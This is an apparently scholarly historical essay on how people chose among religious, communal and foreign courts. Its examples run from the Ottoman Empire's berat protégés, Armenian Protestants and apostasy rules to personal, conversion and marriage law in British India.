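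Leaders also made concessions. Communities began to let daughters inherit something so that they would not go to the kadi for more, and some communal courts encouraged this. Kuran argues that this is why communal law gradually came to resemble Islamic law. If he is right, the kadi's court changed the law even for families who never used it, although no official had ordered the change.

The process may have gone further in Damascus. Kuran reports that Al-Qattan later found no mention of communal courts in the city's Islamic registers and concluded that none existed there. Kuran replies, correctly, that people can have a right without using it, but a right to go to a communal court is of little use in a city that has none. Still, the lack of any mention does not prove that Damascus had no communal courts, because kadis had little reason to record what rabbis and priests decided, and communities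 hid their finances from the tax collector.

### Buying a European court

European merchants in the empire had their own courts under the capitulations, agreements in which the sultan granted privileges to the subjects of friendly states. A French consul, for example, judged disputes among the French. Ottoman officials regarded these privileges as the sultan's gift. Every new ambassador and consul needed a berat, the kind of charter that a patriarch held. *Between protection by international law* compares the consuls' position over their merchants to that of the heads of the millets.

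Consuls hired local Christians and Jews as interpreters, and a berat gave each interpreter the privileges of a foreigner. In the eighteenth century embassies began selling these berats to merchants who did no interpreting. A merchant who held one was a protégé of the embassy's country and paid 3 percent duty on imports instead of the 10 percent that non-Muslim subjects generally paid. He could also use the consul's court and European law as long as no Muslim was a party to the dispute. The price of English protection had been between 2,500 and 6,000 kuruş, and it rose to 10,000 when the Black Sea opened to foreign shipping in 1795. *The Price of Legal Institutions* (Artunç 2015) found that merchants bought berats from several countries and switched courts as it suited them.

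Foreign protection also let people escape a community's jurisdiction without leaving its religion. Some Egyptian Jews used it to stop rabbinical courts from enforcing judgments against them. Others found that it brought new obligations when Austria-Hungary asked Jews under its protection to join a military campaign against Italy.

The sultans saw the trade in berats as a threat. In 1802 they introduced their own licence for non-Muslim merchants who traded with Europe. After an Ottoman order of 1806, the European powers agreed to stop selling berats, but consuls issued letters of protection instead, which needed no Ottoman approval.

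### Why Muslims fell behind in trade

In the eighteenth century Muslims still competed successfully in much of the empire's commerce. Between 1779 and 1781 they made up 64 percent of the Ottoman subjects shipping goods from Istanbul, a city that was about 58 percent Muslim. By 1884 only three of the 33 exporters in Trabzon, a Black Sea port with a small Muslim majority, were Turks. In 1912 Muslims were 81 percent of the empire's population but only 15 percent of the 18,063 important local traders named in official yearbooks. Greeks made up 43 percent and Armenians 23 percent. The figures, which Kuran assembled, do not all measure the same thing, but they leave little doubt that the Muslim share of trade fell.

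Kuran's explanation is that only non-Muslims could choose their law. Islamic inheritance rules split a merchant's estate among many relatives, which kept businesses small and short-lived, and Islamic law did not recognise a company as a legal person. This put no group at a disadvantage while everyone in the region did business in much the same way. Then western Europeans developed large companies, banks and insurance. Local Christians and Jews could join these businesses and rely on consular courts to enforce the contracts. The rule meant to keep Muslims under Islamic law, which was considered superior, now harmed them, because they had to wait for the whole legal system to change.

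He rebuts some older explanations well. Muslims had always served in the army while non-Muslims were exempt, so military service cannot explain why the gap opened when it did. The Islamic ban on interest cannot explain it either, because Muslims had lent at interest for centuries. He also points out that Muslim merchants kept their position in inland towns without consuls. This last point is weaker than it looks, because consuls settled where Europeans traded, so Christians in the ports with consuls had European customers and contacts as well as European courts.

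Cihan Artunç attributes Muslims' loss of ground in commerce to the number of courts rather than the content of Islamic law. His model, summarised in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Cihan Artunç is studying legal pluralism in the Ottoman Empire*, starts with two people making a contract that more than one court might hear a dispute about. Neither can be sure which court will enforce it, so they invest less than they would under a single court. A merchant with access to an extra court can wait until a dispute arises and then pick the court that favours him. That option is worth paying for even if the extra court's law is no better. Merchants with fewer courts keep losing to those with more and eventually leave the market. On this account, Muslims would have lost ground even if Islamic commercial law had been excellent.

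Artunç and Saleh (2023), in *The Demand for Extraterritoriality*, tested the two ideas against each other in Egypt, a largely self-governing part of the empire, using its censuses of 1848 and 1868. If European law was much better, non-Muslims should have sought it in large numbers, but Egypt had only 600 to 1,000 protégés, about 7 percent of the non-Muslims of Cairo and Alexandria in 1848 and 8 percent in 1868. Protégés also did not favour the countries with the most modern business law.

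Contact with Europeans did predict protection. A man's chance of being a protégé was normally about 3 percent. It doubled when the share of Europeans in his occupation rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, and increased by three-quarters when the share of Europeans among his neighbours rose by the same measure. Artunç and Saleh conclude that people sought protection mainly to be sure which law would govern their dealings with a particular foreigner. Egypt had more than fifteen consular jurisdictions, and a plaintiff had to sue in the defendant's court. An Egyptian who won a case against an Italian in the Italian consul's court might have to fight the appeal in Ancona.

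The Egyptian figures count against Kuran's view that Ottoman subjects moved to European law in large numbers. He had cited estimates of 200,000 Ottoman subjects under Austrian protection at the end of the eighteenth century and 120,000 under Russian protection by 1808. The Egyptian figures make these totals look doubtful, but they cannot disprove totals for the whole empire, especially since the Russians protected mostly Greeks. The censuses also don't record contracts, so Artunç and Saleh inferred business dealings from jobs and addresses. They admit that European neighbours may simply have told people about the advantages of European law. Even a small number of protégés could have mattered a great deal if they were the biggest merchants.

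Neither account deals fully with the tax advantage. A berat combined a lower import duty with access to a court, so we cannot infer from its price how much merchants valued the court. The seven-point difference in duty alone might have driven competitors out of the import trade. *The Sultan's Merchants, the Merchant's Sultan* also reports that the number of merchants holding the sultan's own licence rose steadily. That licence kept them within Ottoman institutions, so European law was evidently not the only thing they wanted.

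Other scholars give political explanations. Malik, in *Was the Middle East's economic descent a legal or political failure?*, objects that the effects of Islamic law cannot be traced without asking who enforced it and in whose interest. Pamuk, in *Changes in factor markets in the Ottoman Empire, 1500–1800*, argues that merchants never had enough influence over the state to get the institutions they needed, while the institutions through which the state borrowed changed a good deal. The concessions to Venice support this view, because they show that the sultans could rewrite the rules of evidence when they had a reason to. Kuran gives too much weight to Islamic law as an obstacle and too little to the lack of powerful people who wanted it changed. He is still persuasive on the narrower point that, while the rules remained unchanged, non-Muslims had ways round them that Muslims did not.

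These workarounds may have helped keep the rules in place. In *Set and Forget?*, Ağır and Artunç argue that access to foreign law gave the non-Muslim commercial elite less reason to demand reform at home. Still, by the 1850s Istanbul, Cairo and Alexandria had secular commercial courts open to people of every religion, and by the 1860s the empire had more than a hundred, staffed by officials and merchants, according to *Regulating Commerce*. But the consular courts stayed open, and Artunç finds that the French commercial code the empire adopted in 1850 did not reverse the protégés' dominance. In Egypt the overlap lasted until 1875, when new Mixed Courts took over disputes between Egyptians and Europeans, and between Europeans of different nationalities, under a version of French law.

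## Dissenters, converts and new communities in the late Ottoman Empire, 1800 to 1918

By the 1850s an Armenian and a Muslim in Istanbul could take a business dispute to a court open to both, but the empire had no such court for marriage. Changing community could therefore still change which law governed a person's marriage, and the rules depended on which community the person left and which they joined.

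Anyone could become a Muslim, and converts came under Islamic law at once. Leaving Islam was a capital offence. A Christian who moved from one church to another broke no Islamic rule, but the patriarchs treated the move as desertion, and since the 1690s they had often obtained the government's help in preventing it.

### The divided marriage under Ottoman rules

When a Christian wife converted to Islam, Hanafi doctrine had the kadi invite her husband to convert too, because Islamic law does not allow a Muslim woman to have a non-Muslim husband. The marriage continued if he agreed. If he remained a Christian, the kadi dissolved it, even if the Church did not allow divorce, and young children followed the Muslim parent. Neither spouse could then inherit from the other, because the Hanafis did not allow inheritance between Muslims and non-Muslims. Conversion therefore gave a woman whose bishop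 would not let her leave her husband a way to end the marriage, and it might also bring her the children, but she could not later return to Christianity.

If the husband had converted instead, the marriage would have survived, since a Muslim man may have a Christian or Jewish wife. The young children would have become Muslims in either case.

A Muslim wife who became a Christian had no lawful way to leave Islam. Hanafi jurists prescribed imprisonment for female apostates until they returned to Islam, rather than death, the penalty for men. In the school's standard view, a wife's apostasy ended her marriage immediately. Some jurists saw that unhappy wives might use this rule to escape their marriages, and held that the marriage continued or that the authorities should make her return to Islam and remarry the same man for a small sum. Her children remained Muslims, and she could not inherit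 from her Muslim relatives.

If an Armenian wife became a Protestant in 1840, the state still counted her as an Armenian because it did not recognise a Protestant community. In law she was therefore a dissenter rather than a convert. Her marriage stood, and the patriarch she had rejected still had authority over it.

### How the Armenian Protestants became a community

The Armenian Catholics had already escaped the same position. They were numerous in Istanbul, and the government had been expelling them from the city when France took up their cause. The Armenian Catholic Archeparchy of Istanbul dates their recognition to a decree of 6 January 1830, which gave them their own civil leader. The Protestants were far fewer and had no Catholic power supporting them.

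American missionaries began working among the Armenians of Istanbul in 1831. They said they wanted to reform the Armenian Church from within, not to found another. *The Armenian Protestants* (Tchilingirian, 1991) recounts that pressure from the patriarch forced them to close their school in 1837, but that they still gained about 500 followers. They were tactless reformers. William Goodell, the mission's founder, considered the Armenian Church "exceedingly corrupt" and its devotion to the saints idolatrous.

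Matteos Chuhajiyan became patriarch in 1844. According to Marmara University, he made inquiries and learned that hundreds of people in Istanbul were secretly Protestant. He first tried to persuade them by giving them advice and arranging public debates between Armenian clergymen and the missionaries. When this failed, senior clergy urged him to be harsher, and in 1846 he demanded that the Protestants sign a declaration. He excommunicated those who refused.

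*Civil and Religious Liberty in Turkey* (1875), by the American clergyman Prime, describes what happened to the excommunicated Armenians. The Church forbade other Armenians to employ them, help them or associate with them, which cut them off from their usual livelihoods. People stoned them in the streets, and the patriarch imprisoned some of them. They could appeal only to the sultan, because they were still legally under the patriarch. *Islam and Missions* (1911) adds that Turkish judges and police officers helped carry out the patriarch's orders. Both accounts come from supporters of the missions, who had good reason to stress the cruelty. In its later orders, the government admitted only to "difficulty and embarrassment", though it also had to forbid the patriarch and his priests to interfere.

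These orders are the best evidence of what happened to marriages and burials. As among the Orthodox, excommunication ruled out a church wedding or funeral, and the only other place to marry was the kadi's court. In 1847 the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, told an Istanbul official to issue Protestants free marriage permits and register their births and deaths. In 1850 the sultan ordered his officials to help them with cemeteries. Evidently Protestants had not been able to get these services reliably before.

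The Protestants petitioned the foreign minister in February 1846, then the British, Prussian and American diplomats, and finally the sultan. The minister spoke to Patriarch Matteos in March, and after long negotiations Matteos announced from his cathedral pulpit that religion was free in Turkey. In May the government allowed the Protestants to return to ordinary life and obtain credit. But on 21 June Matteos excommunicated all Protestants permanently and ordered his churches to read out the anathema every year. On 1 July forty people formed the first Armenian Evangelical Church. By the end of the year there were four such churches, with about 140 members in total.

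Stratford Canning, the British ambassador, and Lord Cowley, who replaced him while he was away, then pressed for separate recognition. They obtained it in stages:

- In November 1847 the grand vizier issued an order recognising the Protestants as a separate community. A later minister could have withdrawn it, which would have put them back under the patriarch.
- In November 1850 the sultan issued a decree in his own name, which gave them an elected head, the "Agent of the Protestants".
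- In 1853 he issued another, threatening to punish anyone who disobeyed, because some provincial governors had not been protecting them.

The Protestant churches had only about 240 members at the start of 1850, so this extensive diplomacy was on behalf of very few people.

### Protection through a new community

The government never accepted that an Armenian could reject the patriarch's authority and belong to no community. In the decree reproduced in World History Commons' *Ottoman Decree Regarding Protestants, 1850*, the sultan attributed the Protestants' troubles to their "not being placed under a separate and special jurisdiction", so he gave them one. Their agent worked with the ministry of police and had charge of the register of members. Members needed his seal to apply for a passport or a marriage licence.

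Recognition therefore protected Protestants, but only as members of a group. Prime explains that every non-Muslim subject had to belong to a recognised community. An Armenian who had stopped believing in the Church's teaching, or a couple who wanted to marry without religious approval, could gain nothing from the decree of 1850 unless they became Protestants. A Protestant who quarrelled with the agent would have been in much the same difficulty as before, although the agent was at least elected.

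The arrangement may also have made a permanent split more likely. The missionaries' followers began as reformers who wanted to stay in their Church. Once the patriarch had expelled them, the state could not protect their right to remain, but it could let them leave as a group. But the government's policy was probably not the main cause. Tchilingirian summarises the historian Leon Arpee, who gives four reasons for the break: churches in America wanted visible results, the Eastern churches were intolerant, the two sides' doctrines differed too much, and from 1842 the United States protected its missionaries whether or not they made converts. Arpee thought the Protestants were already seceding before the anathema, which would mean that the state only gave legal form to a division that had already happened.

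Armenian critics later complained that the new church had failed to reform the old one and had weakened the Armenian people's solidarity. But relations improved, and by the 1890s the two churches could work together on a modern Armenian New Testament.

### The penalty for leaving Islam

The Ottoman government could recognise Protestants without changing Islamic law because they had already been Christians. It found apostasy from Islam much harder to tolerate because the sultan was also caliph, the claimed successor to the Prophet as leader of the Muslims, and could hardly announce that a rule of Islamic law no longer applied.

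In November 1839 Sultan Abdülmecid issued the Edict of Gülhane, which began the reform period known as the Tanzimat. He promised security of life, honour and property to all his subjects, whatever their religion, along with regular taxation and limits on military service. Historians often treat the edict as the beginning of legal equality between Muslims and non-Muslims, though its wording is more cautious. In it the sultan blamed the empire's decline on neglect of the Koran and of the empire's laws, and promised every accused person a public trial "in conformity with our divine law". That law prescribed death for a man who left Islam, so a court could execute an apostate without breaking the promise.

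In 1843 the Ottoman authorities executed a young Armenian for leaving Islam. He had declared himself a Muslim in Istanbul, changed his mind and fled to Greece. When he came back, according to Prime, officials arrested him and used threats and bribes to try to make him return to Islam. He refused, so they beheaded him and left his body in the street for three days.

The European ambassadors had tried to save the young Armenian and now demanded a guarantee against further executions. On 21 March 1844 the Ottoman government promised Canning that it would prevent "the execution and putting to death of the Christian who is an apostate". Two days later the sultan told Canning in person that nobody would persecute Christians for their religion. The first promise clearly covered someone like the Armenian, who was born a Christian, became a Muslim and then returned to Christianity. It is less clear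 whether the promise covered a person born a Muslim. The British government evidently had doubts, because in the negotiations of 1856 it demanded freedom for converts to Christianity "whether originally a Mohammedan, or originally a Christian".

Selim Deringil has done the most to show how officials handled such cases. *There is no compulsion in religion* (Deringil 2000) looks for patterns in the archival records of conversions between 1839 and 1856. His later book, *Conversion and apostasy in the late Ottoman Empire*, argues that the state responded to religious division with regulation and control. According to Fuat Dündar's review of it, Deringil argues that conversion changed from a personal act into a matter for the bureaucracy. Officials now wanted to know whether a convert had acted freely. Deringil also finds that the reforming statesmen sincerely thought executing apostates violated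 the spirit of the Tanzimat. They nevertheless kept the 1844 ban on such executions out of public view to protect the honour of the caliphate.

Keeping the ban quiet was a sensible compromise for the ministers, who could satisfy the ambassadors without openly quarrelling with the religious scholars. It was less useful to a convert in a provincial town, because if neither he nor the local judge had heard of the ban, his safety would depend on someone telling a consul in time.

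### What the edict of 1856 left out

The Reform Edict of February 1856 went further than the 1839 edict, but most of it was a foreign project. According to Davison's *Reform in the Ottoman Empire, 1856-1876* (1963), the British, French and Austrian ambassadors worked on it with Ottoman ministers throughout January. Britain and France had just fought beside the Ottomans in the Crimean War, and they wanted the edict finished before Russia could join the discussion at the peace conference.

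The edict promised non-Muslims equality in taxation, schools, public employment and military service. It sent criminal and commercial cases between people of different religions to mixed courts, where all witnesses could testify under their own religion's oath. This removed one of the main disadvantages that Christians and Jews had faced in the kadi's court.

The edict gave apostates less protection than the British had asked for. It stated that nobody would be compelled to change religion, which protected people from forced conversion to Islam but did not clearly protect those who wanted to leave it. The assurance that apostates would not be put to death appeared only in a note attached to the edict. A Muslim wife who became a Christian after 1856 had better protection from violence, but neither the edict nor the pledges of 1844 had changed the rules on an apostate's marriage, children or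 inheritance.

Ottoman officials varied in how they treated converts from Islam. *Islam and Missions* reports that in 1857 the police questioned a family that had left Islam and accepted their conversion because nobody had forced it. Two years later the governors of Sivas, Diyarbakır and Kayseri declared that nobody should molest such converts. But in 1864 the government arrested Turkish converts in Istanbul and temporarily closed the mission presses. The fate of those arrested is unknown. The book suggests that a missionary's polemics against Islam may have provoked the arrests, which would imply that officials could tolerate individual converts more easily than a public campaign to make them.

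The edict kept the religious communities but required them to reform. Each had to set up an assembly of clergy and laymen to run its worldly affairs, and fixed salaries were to replace the dues that bishops collected. Parties to an inheritance case could ask for it to go to their community's council if both belonged to the same non-Muslim community. These reforms gave dissenters more influence inside a community but did not make it easier to live outside one. The edict also had no special rule for couples who no longer shared a faith because one spouse had converted.

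Some who had benefited from the old order opposed equality. Many Muslims resented losing a superiority they believed their ancestors had won in battle. Mustafa Reşid Pasha, a leading reformer, protested that his colleagues were moving too quickly and under foreign direction. The Greek clergy disliked losing income and rank. Davison quotes some Greeks who complained that the state now put them on the same level as the Jews: "We were content with the superiority of Islam." Ordinary Christians welcomed most of the edict but not military service, and the government let them pay to avoid it.

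### The Suryani and the meaning of millet

After 1856 smaller Christian groups had more reason to seek separate recognition. The Suryani, or Syriac Orthodox Christians, lived mostly in what are now south-eastern Turkey, northern Iraq and north-eastern Syria. In 1782 they had asked to come under the Armenian patriarch, because he was in Istanbul and could represent them there in a dispute with Catholics. For decades they seem not to have minded that officials classed them with the Armenians.

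Around 1870 the Suryani began to object strongly to Armenian leaders' claims that they were Armenians. Counting them as Armenians would have increased the Armenians' official numbers and given them a claim to Suryani churches and monasteries. Seats on provincial councils and the right to collect some taxes were also at stake. The Suryani patriarch, Peter IV, went to Istanbul and then to London to ask for support. In a letter to the Ottoman ambassador in London, he argued that his people had their own language, prayers and clergy and had always been independent.

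In 1888 Hanna Safar, a rich Suryani headman in the district of Midyat, complained that villagers were registering with the government as Armenians, Catholics or Protestants while still going to Suryani churches for baptism, communion and marriage. They probably wanted to pay less tax, since community leaders often collected it and some had negotiated better terms than others. This was a kind of forum shopping, with people choosing a tax collector instead of a court. Safar asked the Suryani patriarch to refuse the sacraments to anyone who would not register as Suryani. He had a personal interest, because his family was trying to dominate the district. But his proposal also shows how official recognition could give leaders a new reason to police their members, since villagers who registered elsewhere now threatened the whole community's standing.

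According to a recent interpretation, the Suryani case reflects a new way of governing. On this view, the state before the reforms needed to know only whether a subject was a Muslim or a dhimmi. After abandoning that ranking, it expected everyone to belong to a millet but had no fixed list of millets, so groups had to come forward and prove from history that they existed. By the 1907 census, officials were using twenty categories, including Vlachs, Cossacks and Yezidis.

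Ueno's study of the Ottoman registers, by contrast, finds no official status attached to the word millet even in this period, although modern accounts commonly say that the Catholics became a millet in 1830 and the Protestants in 1850. In the talks over the Catholics, Ottoman negotiators refused to appoint a second patriarch, arguing that the Armenians were a single millet. The 1850 edict that Ueno cites called the Protestants a *cemaat*, or congregation, and the 1876 constitution used the same word for all non-Muslim communities. The 1882 census law classified people by confession. When millet did appear on identity papers, from about 1904, it meant only Muslim, Christian or Jew.

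The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Ueno is persuasive about the word "millet", and nobody has found a law that defines a millet or the steps for becoming one. But the government sorted its subjects through censuses, identity papers and council seats, whatever it called the categories. The Suryani evidence shows this well from the community's side, but it is weaker evidence of what the state intended, because much of it comes from the patriarch's own archive, and community leaders had good reason to emphasise the danger. The Suryani were also unusual in having to prove that they were a separate community, which Greeks in Istanbul did not have to do, because their neighbours were trying to absorb them.

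### Did recognition lead to separatism and violence?

The empire lost most of its European territory between 1800 and 1913, and communal killing broke out in Mount Lebanon, Damascus, Macedonia and eastern Anatolia. Historians disagree about how far the recognition of communities was responsible.

The case against recognition rests on the incentives it created. If larger communities get more churches, taxes and council seats, people have a stake in which community their neighbours choose. The clearest example is the Bulgarians, who had long resented their Greek bishops. Davison thinks they were probably the Christians who most welcomed the 1856 edict. In 1870 the sultan gave them their own church and allowed further districts to join it if two-thirds of the Orthodox inhabitants wished. In Macedonia, armed bands later used threats and murder to make villages declare for the Greek or the Bulgarian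 side.

But Serbs revolted in 1804 and Greeks in 1821, before the state had recognised the Catholics or Protestants and before the Tanzimat began. Neither Ottoman Jews, who obtained an official chief rabbi in 1835, nor the Protestants ever rose against the sultan. Recognition was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a revolt. The groups that broke away tended to live together in large numbers and to have a foreign army willing to help them.

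Foreign intervention is therefore one of the main rival explanations. Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces in 1853 on the pretext of protecting Orthodox Christians, and other powers became protectors of other communities, much as their consuls had sold protection to individual merchants. This gave small groups a reason to seek a patron, and gave Muslims a reason to regard their Christian neighbours as clients of a foreign power. Ussama Makdisi argues that foreign intervention and the reforms together pushed communal identities in the Arab provinces into a new form.

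Another explanation is that equality itself provoked the violence. Reşid had warned that abolishing the distinction between rulers and ruled would cause trouble in the provinces. Violence broke out in Maraş and some Syrian towns after the edict of 1856, and a missionary in Anatolia reported in 1858 that Muslims hated both the Europeans they blamed for the edict and the Christians who benefited from it. This explanation fits Damascus, where Muslims massacred Christians in 1860, better than Macedonia, where much of the fighting was between Christians.

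Recognition probably mattered most in mixed districts, where it turned existing rivalries into contests over numbers. It explains much less about the destruction of the Armenians. The Ottoman government itself organised their deportation and mass killing in 1915, and disputes over bishops or council seats do not account for that. Separate status did not save the Armenian Protestants, who had been a recognised community for 65 years. Protestants had 137 churches in Turkey in 1914, and Tchilingirian records that the deportations and massacres wiped out the Armenian evangelical churches in Asia Minor. In July 1916 the government also dissolved the Armenian patriarchate in Istanbul.

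## Hindu, Muslim and Christian personal law in British India, 1772 to 1947

The British in India also kept separate marriage and inheritance laws for different religious communities. The sultans had left each community's clergy to apply its laws, but in India British judges applied Hindu law to Hindus and Islamic law to Muslims, much as the Frankish count had judged people by the law of their birth. Caste councils and village assemblies continued to settle disputes, mostly without the state's backing.

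### The plan of 1772

The East India Company, a London trading company, acquired the right to Bengal's revenues in 1765 and needed courts to secure that income. Its governor, Warren Hastings, drew up a judicial plan, which his government adopted on 21 August 1772. Rosanne Rocher's *The creation of Anglo-Hindu law* (2012) treats that date as the birth of Anglo-Hindu law. Under the plan's key clause, which appears in *Reinterpreting Texts* (2013), judges had to follow the Koran for Muslims and the "Shaster" for Hindus in suits about inheritance, marriage, caste and "other religious usages and institutions". By "Shaster", Hastings meant the shastras, Sanskrit treatises on law and religious duty.

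In 1781 Parliament confirmed the principle for the Crown's court in Calcutta and extended it to contracts. It also required the court to decide suits between a Hindu and a Muslim by the defendant's law.

The plan provided for only two religions. *The Marital Patchwork of Colonial South Asia* (Sharafi 2010) points out that it ignored Sikhs, Jains, Buddhists, Zoroastrians, Jews and many Indian Christians. Judges later treated Sikhs and Jains as Hindu sects so that the promise would cover them. A British paper reproduced by British History Online put Portuguese, Armenians, Indian Christians and the illegitimate children of British men into a single legal class.

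The British could have introduced English law instead, as they had in New York. Burset (2013) argues that keeping non-English law in Bengal was a political choice. Policymakers thought English law would encourage commerce and tie a colony more closely to Britain, but they disagreed about whether they wanted that. Lauren Benton's *A Place for the State* (2001) notes that governments and chartered companies were also reluctant to pay for an elaborate judiciary, and that administrators thought existing legal forums helped to keep order.

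### How two codes formed

A British judge who read neither Sanskrit nor Arabic could not apply Hindu or Muslim law by himself. He established the facts from witnesses and documents, then asked a pandit (a scholar of Sanskrit law) or a maulvi (a Muslim scholar) what the law was. Janaki Nair, in *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India*, traces these advisers from their appointment to the Calcutta court in 1777 until 1864, when the government stopped using them.

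The British distrusted the advisers almost from the start and wanted books that judges could use to check their advice. In 1773 Hastings had eleven pandits compile a digest of Hindu law. Nathaniel Halhed, a Company servant, translated it into English from a Persian version of the Sanskrit. William Jones, a Crown judge, thought Halhed's text still left judges dependent on the pandits. He planned a larger digest, which H.T. Colebrooke completed after Jones's death and published in 1798.

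For Islamic law, maulvis chose the Hedaya, a medieval manual of the Hanafi school. Charles Hamilton's English version was also translated from a translation. *The Two Husbands of Vera Tiscenko* (De 2010) adds that the Hedaya gave less of the reasoning behind its rules than other manuals did, and that an 1870 edition left out still more to save money.

Precedent then made the law harder to change. A pandit could take local practice into account each time a judge consulted him, but once a court had published its reading of a text, later judges generally followed it. In 1903 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the empire, called it "extremely dangerous" to let lawyers deduce new rules from ancient Islamic texts. A Muslim judge in Calcutta had done this, using Arabic sources to defend endowments that benefited a founder's own family.

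Many Hindus had never lived by the Sanskrit texts, and officials came to recognise this. A Bombay regulation of 1827 put local usage ahead of written Hindu or Islamic law. In 1868 the Privy Council considered whether a widow in Ramnad, in southern India, could adopt a son for her dead husband without his express authority. It ruled that "clear proof of usage will outweigh the written text of law".

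Clear proof was hard to produce, however. A custom had to be ancient, invariable and consistent with the general law, and judges could still refuse it on moral grounds. Among the Pallis and Vanniyans, two southern castes, a woman could marry again while her first husband was alive. In 1914 the Madras High Court refused to recognise this custom, calling it contrary to public policy and morality. The Sanskrit texts treated marriage as a sacrament and did not provide for divorce, so the ruling denied these women a freedom that their communities allowed.

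### How much did the British invent?

Nair argues that the British gave scriptural texts an authority they had never had before, and that Hindu law became more Brahmin and Muslim law more strictly Islamic as a result. British demand also led scholars to write many new scripture-like Sanskrit law books in the decades around 1800. One of them, the *Malayala Vyavahara Mala*, was almost certainly written because officials in newly conquered Malabar needed something to consult. A British judge rediscovered it in 1877 and made it the basis of a digest of south Indian law.

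Still, "invented" is too strong a word for much of this law. Hindu jurists had disagreed since about the twelfth century over whether a son co-owned the family estate from birth or acquired his rights only when his father died. Colebrooke arranged this existing dispute into two schools and then subdivided one of them, apparently to match the schools of Islamic law. Pandits and maulvis also chose and interpreted the texts, and Brahmins gained considerable standing by doing so. The colonial state mainly chose one version of each law and enforced it in court. For a Palli wife, this changed the content of the law as well as its form.

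Benton's *Law and Colonial Cultures* (2002) contrasts "multicentric" legal orders, in which the state is one authority among many, with state-centred ones, in which the state at least claims to rank above the others. Benton argues that litigants helped bring about the change from the first to the second, which most accounts treat as imposed by colonisers. In her account, it also grew out of jurisdictional politics, meaning conflicts over which courts should exist and what they could decide. Colonised people appealed to state courts, sometimes before the colonial state had claimed sovereignty. A man who took his quarrel from a caste council to a Company judge wanted only to win, but every such case made the Company's court more important and the council less so.

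This explains why people kept using courts they had reason to dislike, which an account of the law as imposed cannot explain. The two sides were still unequal. Although litigants could choose where to take a case, the British decided which legal texts the judge would consult.

### Looking for a better marriage law

Sharafi tests the idea on marriage cases from Bombay and finds that most attempts to change courts failed. The litigants include Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, whose leaders had drafted a marriage act for them in 1865.

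Eleanora Wadia was a London actress whose Parsi husband deserted her in 1912. She travelled to Bombay to sue for restitution of conjugal rights, a remedy from the English church courts that let a judge order a spouse to come home. Parliament had abolished imprisonment for disobeying such an order in 1884, but courts in India could still impose it. She won, then lost on appeal because the couple's permanent home was in England.

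Poorer Parsis sought divorces in Baroda, a neighbouring state under an Indian prince, where Parsi couples could divorce by consent in a day by signing a release. A local lawyer counted 93 of these releases between 1885 and 1910. Bombay's courts would not accept them from couples who lived in Bombay. One husband signed his release by post while studying in London, and did not learn that it was invalid until after his wife had remarried.

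The only person who succeeded was a tea-shop keeper of Persian Zoroastrian descent, who moved to Yazd, in Persia, and took a second wife, which the act of 1865 forbade in British India. The Bombay court could do nothing to him except dissolve his first marriage, as his abandoned wife had asked.

Sharafi concludes that money helped less than a willingness to move permanently, and that the hope of a lucky result kept people attached to colonial law even when they lost. Her court records probably overrepresent the failures, since spouses who were both content with a Baroda release had no reason to go before a judge.

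### What converts kept

People could also change which law governed them by changing their religion. Under Hindu law, a Hindu who became a Christian or a Muslim lost caste and with it the right to inherit. Islamic law barred apostates from inheriting from Muslims.

The Caste Disabilities Removal Act of 1850 stopped the Company's courts from enforcing rules that took property or inheritance rights from people who renounced a religion, were expelled from it or lost caste. The act therefore helped dissenters as well as converts, because a man expelled from his caste kept his inheritance even if he joined no other community. Hindu petitioners objected that a son inherited partly because he performed the rites for his dead father, which a Christian son would not do. Their objection had merit, because the act let a convert keep a benefit of Hindu law after giving up the duty attached to it.

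It did not settle which law governed the convert's own estate. Matthew Abraham, a Protestant from southern India whose family had been Christian for generations, died in 1842 without a will. His brother Francis claimed a share of the property, arguing that the brothers had lived as an undivided Hindu family, but Matthew's widow, Charlotte, disagreed.

In *Abraham v Abraham* (1863), the Privy Council held that Hindu law no longer bound a convert to Christianity, who could give it up along with the religion or, "if he thinks fit", continue to live by it. To determine which Matthew Abraham had chosen, the court looked at the habits of the class he had joined. He had a European wife and had lived accordingly, so Hindu joint ownership did not apply.

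This was an unusually liberal rule, because it made a person's law depend partly on how he chose to live. In practice, though, a judge decided after the man's death how he had chosen to live, and De notes that courts relied on evidence such as converts' dress and table manners. The Indian Succession Act of 1865 soon ended this choice as a general freedom by laying down one law of inheritance for most people who were neither Hindu nor Muslim, including Indian Christians.

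A Hindu who became a Christian was still married to the Hindu spouse, even if that spouse rejected the convert, and anyone who remarried risked prosecution for bigamy. The Native Converts' Marriage Dissolution Act of 1866 allowed courts to dissolve such marriages. If the Hindu spouse deserted or repudiated the convert for six months because of the conversion, the convert could sue for the marriage to resume. The judge questioned the Hindu spouse and, if he or she refused to resume the marriage, normally adjourned the case for a year. If the spouse still refused after the year, the judge dissolved the marriage and both could remarry.

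A convert could not use the act to end a marriage if the spouse was willing to stay in it. De points out that the act also excluded marriages to Muslims, Christians and Jews, and that it helped only converts to Christianity.

None of this helped couples who wanted to marry outside every religious law. The Brahmo Samaj, a Hindu reform movement with its own simpler ceremonies, campaigned for a civil marriage law from the 1860s. The Indian act of 1872 let a couple marry before a registrar only if each declared that he or she did not profess Christianity, Judaism, Hinduism, Islam, Zoroastrianism, Buddhism, Sikhism or Jainism. If either partner was a Christian, a separate Christian marriage act applied. The 1872 act thus fell well short of the freedom to choose both partner and faith that, as Chatterjee observes in *English Law, Brahmo Marriage, and the Problem of Religious Difference*, civil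 marriage appears to offer.

The act at least recognised people who belonged to no community, which the Ottoman government never had. But a believing Hindu and a believing Muslim who wanted to marry each other had to declare, truthfully or not, that they followed neither religion. An amendment of 1923 let Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs and Jains marry one another without the declaration, but those who did had to leave the joint family and its law of inheritance. Sharafi says that few couples used civil marriage, because of what they had to give up.

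### Leaving Islam to end a marriage

Muslim wives had found that they could end a marriage faster by renouncing Islam. A Muslim husband could divorce his wife at will, but a wife could obtain a divorce only with his consent, under a power he had delegated to her in the marriage contract, or on a few narrow grounds such as his impotence. The Hedaya contained the Hanafi rule that apostasy ends a marriage, and British judges applied it without the imprisonment that Hanafi law prescribed for the wife. The jurist Syed Ameer Ali complained that the courts had turned a penalty for apostasy into a privilege.

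Ameer Ali cited medieval jurists of Balkh and Samarkand who thought that a wife's conversion to Christianity or Judaism should not end her marriage, since a Muslim man could marry a Christian or a Jew. In 1910 the Allahabad High Court rejected this argument and followed the standard textbooks, under which her conversion ended the marriage. De finds no serious challenge to that rule in later cases up to 1938.

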